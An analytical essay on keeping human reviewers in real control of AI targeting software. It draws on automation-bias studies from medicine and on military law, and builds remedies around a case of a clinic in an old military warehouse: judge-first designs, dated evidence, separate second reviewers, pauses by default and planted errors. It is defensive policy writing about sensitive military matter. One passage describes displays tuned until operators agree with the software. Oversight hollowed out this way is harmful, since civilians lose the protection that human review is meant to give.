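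Amoroso and Tamburrini object to fixing one level of human control for every weapon. If people had to choose each target, navies would have to give up the guns they have long used to shoot down incoming missiles with little risk to civilians. If commanders only set limits in advance, nobody could respond when civilians entered the area. They therefore propose requiring levels 1 and 2 unless states have agreed on an exception. A fuller version from 2019, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, sets out the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. Weapons that loiter, learn or fly in swarms are less predictable, which is a reason for more control.

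One of the exceptions looks too generous. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 3 for targets known in advance because, they argue, people already made the real decision during planning. The warehouse is such a target, and so was the school in Minab. They add that the person approving the attack can check whether anything has changed, but that person can do so only with newer information than the planners had. The exception would be safer if it lapsed when the evidence passed a certain age.

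The levels also describe only the last step of an attack. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that targeting can occupy hundreds of people for months, and that even an autonomous weapon works within limits that people have programmed. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for dropping the phrase "human in the loop" and distinguishes control by designers and testers, by operators and by supervisors. DiNapoli holds that less control in one of these roles requires more in another. In verification, however, testing can only partly make up for less control in the other roles. Testers can find out how often the software is wrong about warehouses, but they cannot discover that a clinic has moved into a particular warehouse.

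### Judging before seeing the recommendation

One way to reduce deference to software is to hide its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The reviewer can then compare the two and, if they differ, ask why.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that make people think before they take an AI's advice, such as making them wait for the advice or ask for it. In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The advice came from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw the advice at once with an explanation followed it in 64 per cent of cases and found the right ingredient in 8 per cent. Those made to think first followed it in 48 per cent of cases and found the right ingredient in 27 per cent. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time,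 so making people think first recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, including those with good advice, the two groups with AI did equally well and beat the people working alone.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so if an armed force lets operators choose their favourite interface, more errors may get through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, too, users often found the most effective devices frustrating or cumbersome.

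Having people judge before they see a machine's advice can make them less willing to change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings together with an animal's X-ray and radiologists who had to make a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first added no measurable time. But those who judged first then changed only 5 per cent of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less inclined to consult a colleague when they had identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, wanting a second opinion in 9 per cent of such cases, compared with 22 per cent for the other group.

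Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong. On the clearest findings, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time and the others 62 per cent. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 per cent. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, judging first gains 4(1 − p) percentage points and loses 2p, so it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, judging first is worthwhile only if catching one of its errors matters about ten times as much as losing one of its correct answers. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the calculation is only an illustration. In targeting, though, it does not seem excessive to give killing the patients of a clinic ten times the weight of postponing an attack on a warehouse.

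A reviewer who stubbornly insists, against the software, that a building is civilian will at most cause the force to lose a target. The danger comes from a reviewer who has already decided that the building is military and dismisses a warning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in a small sample of 27 people, that the more confident participants were in their first answer, the less often they adopted the AI's. Reviewers should therefore be allowed to use their own judgement to overrule a recommendation to attack, but should need new evidence to overrule a warning.

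Hiding the recommendation is difficult because the worklist itself can reveal it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see in their worklist which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. If targeting software sorts its list by score, a warehouse's position in the list reveals the recommendation before anyone opens the file.

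### Age, uncertainty and evidence against the target

The simplest improvement to the warehouse's page would be to show the date of the picture. Suppose that the picture is five years old and that 5 per cent of military warehouses in the region pass into civilian use each year. After five years, 77 per cent would still be military (0.95⁵). Even if the score of 0.92 was calibrated for the day of the picture, the probability that the warehouse is an ammunition store today would be about 71 per cent (0.92 × 0.77). To show that figure, someone has to estimate how fast warehouses pass into civilian use, and in a war where armies retreat and people flee, 5 per cent a year may be far too low.

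There is some evidence that displaying a model's confidence score helps. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which it brought people's trust closer to the model's actual reliability. That benefit depends on the score being accurate, and a score that doesn't account for the age of the data or the base rate would mislead people more than showing no score. Even a good score only helps reviewers judge how much to doubt the software, without giving them anything to check.

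A system can support human judgement by showing the evidence against a target as well as the evidence for it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) discusses a proposal called evaluative AI, in which the software makes no recommendation but sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer. If the question were whether a warehouse is an ammunition store, old lorries and a fence would count for it, while a lack of military radio traffic and a row of private cars every weekday morning would count against it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which asking people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did.

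Reviewers can see contrary evidence only if someone has collected it, and a force that built its sensors and databases to find enemies may hold little information about clinics. Reviewers might take an empty column for an all-clear, much as breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the software had marked nothing. The display should distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "not searched".

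### When explanations help and when they mislead

The poor design included an explanation of its recommendation. The explanation was correct, since lorries and fences are typical of ammunition stores. It made approval feel better justified but gave no information about the building's present use.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models will make this worse, because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the output deserves. The paper found no study that had tested this directly. According to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who can question an AI rely on it more appropriately than people who read a fixed explanation, but the conversation can also persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

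Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solving mazes followed wrong advice less often when the explanation let them check the suggested route quickly than when checking it was as much work as solving the maze. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

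A useful explanation for the warehouse would therefore name something the reviewer can look up, such as "three military lorries at the north gate, seen once, five years ago". The reviewer can then look for lorries in a newer picture. A coloured patch over the roof, showing which pixels influenced the score, gives the reviewer nothing comparable to check. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that dashboards meant to show how an AI works add complexities that can compromise the control they are supposed to support.

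### A second reviewer with separate sources

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person decides. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos, they calculated that the procedure would be right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who receive the AI's advice. The procedure needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

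A force should copy the separate judgements but not the casting vote. The procedure's gain in accuracy came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People whose own answer differed from wrong advice kept their answer 80 per cent of the time, but the second person, who had the casting vote, sided against the AI's error only 47 per cent of the time. In the warehouse case, if the first reviewer had suspected a clinic, a casting vote might well have put the building back on the list. It would be safer to hold the target whenever the person and the AI disagree, until someone finds new evidence. But this would also hold up many real targets, because in those data the two disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly three out of five of them.

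The 47 per cent is worse than tossing a coin, probably because everyone had judged the same material. A second reviewer of the warehouse therefore needs a source other than the old picture. One reviewer could study imagery while the other, without seeing it, finds out who uses the building from local maps, official registers, aid organisations or people who know the town. This requires staff with the right language skills and clearances, and some buildings will have no second source.

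### Limits on caseload and pauses by default

These measures work only if reviewers have time for them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, whether or not this improved their answer. They moved further under time pressure. This indirectly supports capping the number of cases each reviewer handles. American regulations already set such a cap in medicine, allowing a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical-smear slides in 24 hours. Congress tightened the rules in 1988, after reports that overworked laboratories were missing cancers.

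If a real check takes 45 minutes, each reviewer's cap would be about ten cases a shift. A commander who can accept neither fewer targets nor the cost of more reviewers will be tempted to redefine what counts as a check.

A cap gives reviewers time to doubt a target, but their doubts must also affect whether it stays on the list. In a poor design, a target stays on the list unless someone removes it. With a pause by default, it comes off when its evidence passes an age limit, when reviewers disagree, or when anyone with access to the evidence reports a concern. It returns only when a named commander records what new information justifies putting it back. Under this rule, the Uruzgan analysts' report of children would have suspended the strike.

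Officials reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike, which suggests that a warning is much weaker than a pause. Pauses can also lose their effect if there are too many. If 49 in every 50 turn out to be needless, commanders will start lifting them by habit. Setting different age limits on identifications for different types of target would reduce the number of pauses. An identification of a bridge may stay valid for months, while an identification of a lorry may stay valid only as long as someone keeps it in view.

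### Thresholds, features and no-strike lists

A force can also remove errors before any reviewer sees them. Raising the threshold is the most direct way, though it also misses real targets. In an example from Wolf, only half of the real targets show every feature on a list, so requiring them all misses the other half.

A stricter threshold may also make reviewers more inclined to see a target. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when software sorts cases by likelihood of disease, radiologists who read the suspicious cases may unconsciously change how readily they report cancer.

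Some features of a target stay informative longer than others. Military lorries at a gate show who used the building that day, while ammunition crates seen going in last week bear much more directly on the legal reason for attacking it. A force could give each feature less weight as it ages, but it would then miss enemies who have stayed in the same place for years without drawing attention.

No-strike lists record hospitals, schools and other places that a force must not attack, and software can instantly compare every proposed target with them. The Belgrade embassy was on such a list at the wrong address. To keep the lists current, a force should give each entry a date and a person responsible for it, and take in corrections from health ministries, aid organisations and public maps. Old entries in the target database should lapse until someone renews them, but a clinic should stay on the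 no-strike list, however old its entry, until someone shows that it has gone.

Aid organisations may hesitate to share coordinates that could help someone target them, and an enemy can register an arms store as a clinic. Reviewers may also treat a building's absence from the list as permission to attack, but a building can be missing because nobody added it, as happened with the clinic in the warehouse.

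### Training, planted errors and logs

Experience protects some reviewers from bad advice, though it is unclear how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked at brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of these scans unremarkable when working alone and 23 per cent when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable in both cases. But each group made only 30 such readings, and the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment did lose accuracy. Choosing experienced reviewers is sensible, but other safeguards are needed too.

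Training has to cover the particular system as well as the job. Puscas notes that operators of systems that keep learning in use need extra training, because their understanding of how the system behaves goes out of date. Wolf lists training, selection, working hours and the software's intelligibility among the things that determine whether a reviewer can sense when something looks wrong.

A force can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. It puts buildings it knows are civilian into the review queue with a false military label and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airports similarly insert pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets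 afterwards.

The number of planted errors needed is manageable. If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, the force can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty errors of that kind (0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred requires about 300 planted errors, all caught.

The result is more informative if reviewers record a judgement before they see the label. Suppose they correctly judge 80 of 100 planted buildings to be civilian, then change their minds about 24 of those after seeing the false label. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice, so the over-reliance rate here is 24 out of 80, or 30 per cent. The 20 buildings they misjudged at first are not evidence of reliance, because they made those mistakes before seeing the label. The reviewers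 finish with 44 errors. The force can address 24 of these by changing the workflow, but it needs better pictures or other sources to address the remaining 20.

Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and crude ones make reviewers look better than they are. They are also dangerous in a live system, where a planted target that reviewers miss must never reach a pilot. Exercises are safer but less realistic. Schraagen quotes a warning from engineering that it is easy to demonstrate almost anything "provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". According to a UN transcript, one delegation at the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons asked for realistic simulations for this reason, and wanted tests to reflect how unpredictable combat is.

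Logs allow the test to continue in daily use. A useful log records the reviewer's first judgement, the sources they opened and the dates of those sources, the time spent, and the reason for any change of mind. Investigators can use it to reconstruct a mistake, and a commander can use it to notice that nobody has rejected anything for a week. But if superiors use the log to punish reviewers for being slow, reviewers will learn to open files without reading them.

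### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is less clear whether decision-support systems do, because the software harms nobody by itself. Klonowska argued in 2020 that they should be reviewed too. That seems right where a force adopts the software as its regular way of choosing targets, because that is hard to describe as anything other than a method of warfare.

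The scope of the lawyers' review matters as much as whether they carry one out. The warehouse software would pass a review of its accuracy, since it read the picture correctly. The fault was in the combination of old data, an undated display and reviewers who had only one source. The United States, which is outside the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy, already looks beyond the software in some respects. As DiNapoli notes, its directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and adequate training before a system enters service. For autonomous weapons, the CCW GGE LAWS (2025) draft also called for realistic testing, guidance for everyone in the chain of command, and measures against bias in data sets.

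Software changes faster than lawyers can review it. If every update needed a full review, forces would keep using old versions with known faults. Instead, they could test each update with a fixed set of tests, including the planted errors. They could then repeat the full review when the results worsen or when they want to use the system on new kinds of target or in a new country.

### The warehouse in a better design

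In a better system, the reviewer first sees the warehouse without a score, as one of ten cases that day. The reviewer checks the date of the picture, notes "probably military five years ago" and asks for a newer image. The system then shows the software's assessment, which gives a 92 per cent probability that the building was an ammunition store when the picture was taken and about 71 per cent that it is one now. It also shows that no search for civilian use has been done yet. The target is already on hold because the picture is past the age limit for buildings.

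Meanwhile a second analyst, who has not seen the picture, looks up the address and finds it listed as a clinic in the health authority's register. The analyst adds the building to the no-strike list and alerts the people who maintain the software, because other warehouses that the same army abandoned may have new occupants too.

The work might take two people an hour between them. If the register had been out of date as well, the hold would have lasted until a drone could fly past. If the building had really been an ammunition store, the force would have struck it a day or so later. The design can still fail, for instance if the clinic opened last week in a building that looked military on Monday's pictures.

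### Oversight as a formality

Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, doubts that systems designed to support human judgement leave operators with much control. Developers test a system together with its operators, and when the operators wrongly distrust it, the developers change the display until they comply. Davidovic imagines testers who keep rejecting correct identifications because something nearby looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting detail, and the testers agree with the software more often. Accuracy rises, but the developers have arranged the screen to produce that agreement, which makes it doubtful how much control the operators have.

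If developers judge a display only by how often operators agree with the system, they will sooner or later produce one that hides an object that really is a school bus. If they also count how many planted errors the operators catch, hiding such objects lowers the score. A force could set a minimum for that count and withdraw any version of the display that falls below it. A determined institution could still defeat the test by planting easy errors.

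Davidovic also argues that if a system works better without a person, safety is a poor reason for keeping one. A system that defends a ship against missiles may well work better alone, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions allow for this. For attacks on buildings, the software is being compared with a reviewer who has newer information, which would be lost if the reviewer were removed.

### The cost of delay and the fear of falling behind

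The length of a delay to verify a target should depend on how much harm the target could do in the meantime. Suppose that delaying attacks on 100 buildings by a day reveals that four are civilian, and that bombing one of these would kill ten people on average. The delay saves about 40 lives. It does more harm than good only if the other 96 buildings contribute to more than 40 deaths during that extra day, which is possible if they are launch sites in the middle of a bombardment but unlikely if they are warehouses.

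The remaining objection is that rivals will not accept such limits. DiNapoli replies that the same logic "could argue against any rule or restraint in national security". Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I is a firmer answer. It provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, expressly including the precautions in Article 57.

That settles the legal question but not the military one. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, whom DiNapoli criticises, expect people to lack the time and mental capacity to assess what fast weapons are doing. DiNapoli compares the commander to a conductor, who controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. But a conductor hears a wrong note at once, while a commander may learn only after the attack that a swarm of drones has hit the wrong vehicle.

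The fear of falling behind is most justified where machines fight machines, and much less so where the target is a building. A military that pauses over doubtful buildings will attack fewer of them in the first days of a war. It will mainly give up or postpone targets for which the evidence is old or contradictory, and attacking some of those would have wasted bombs.
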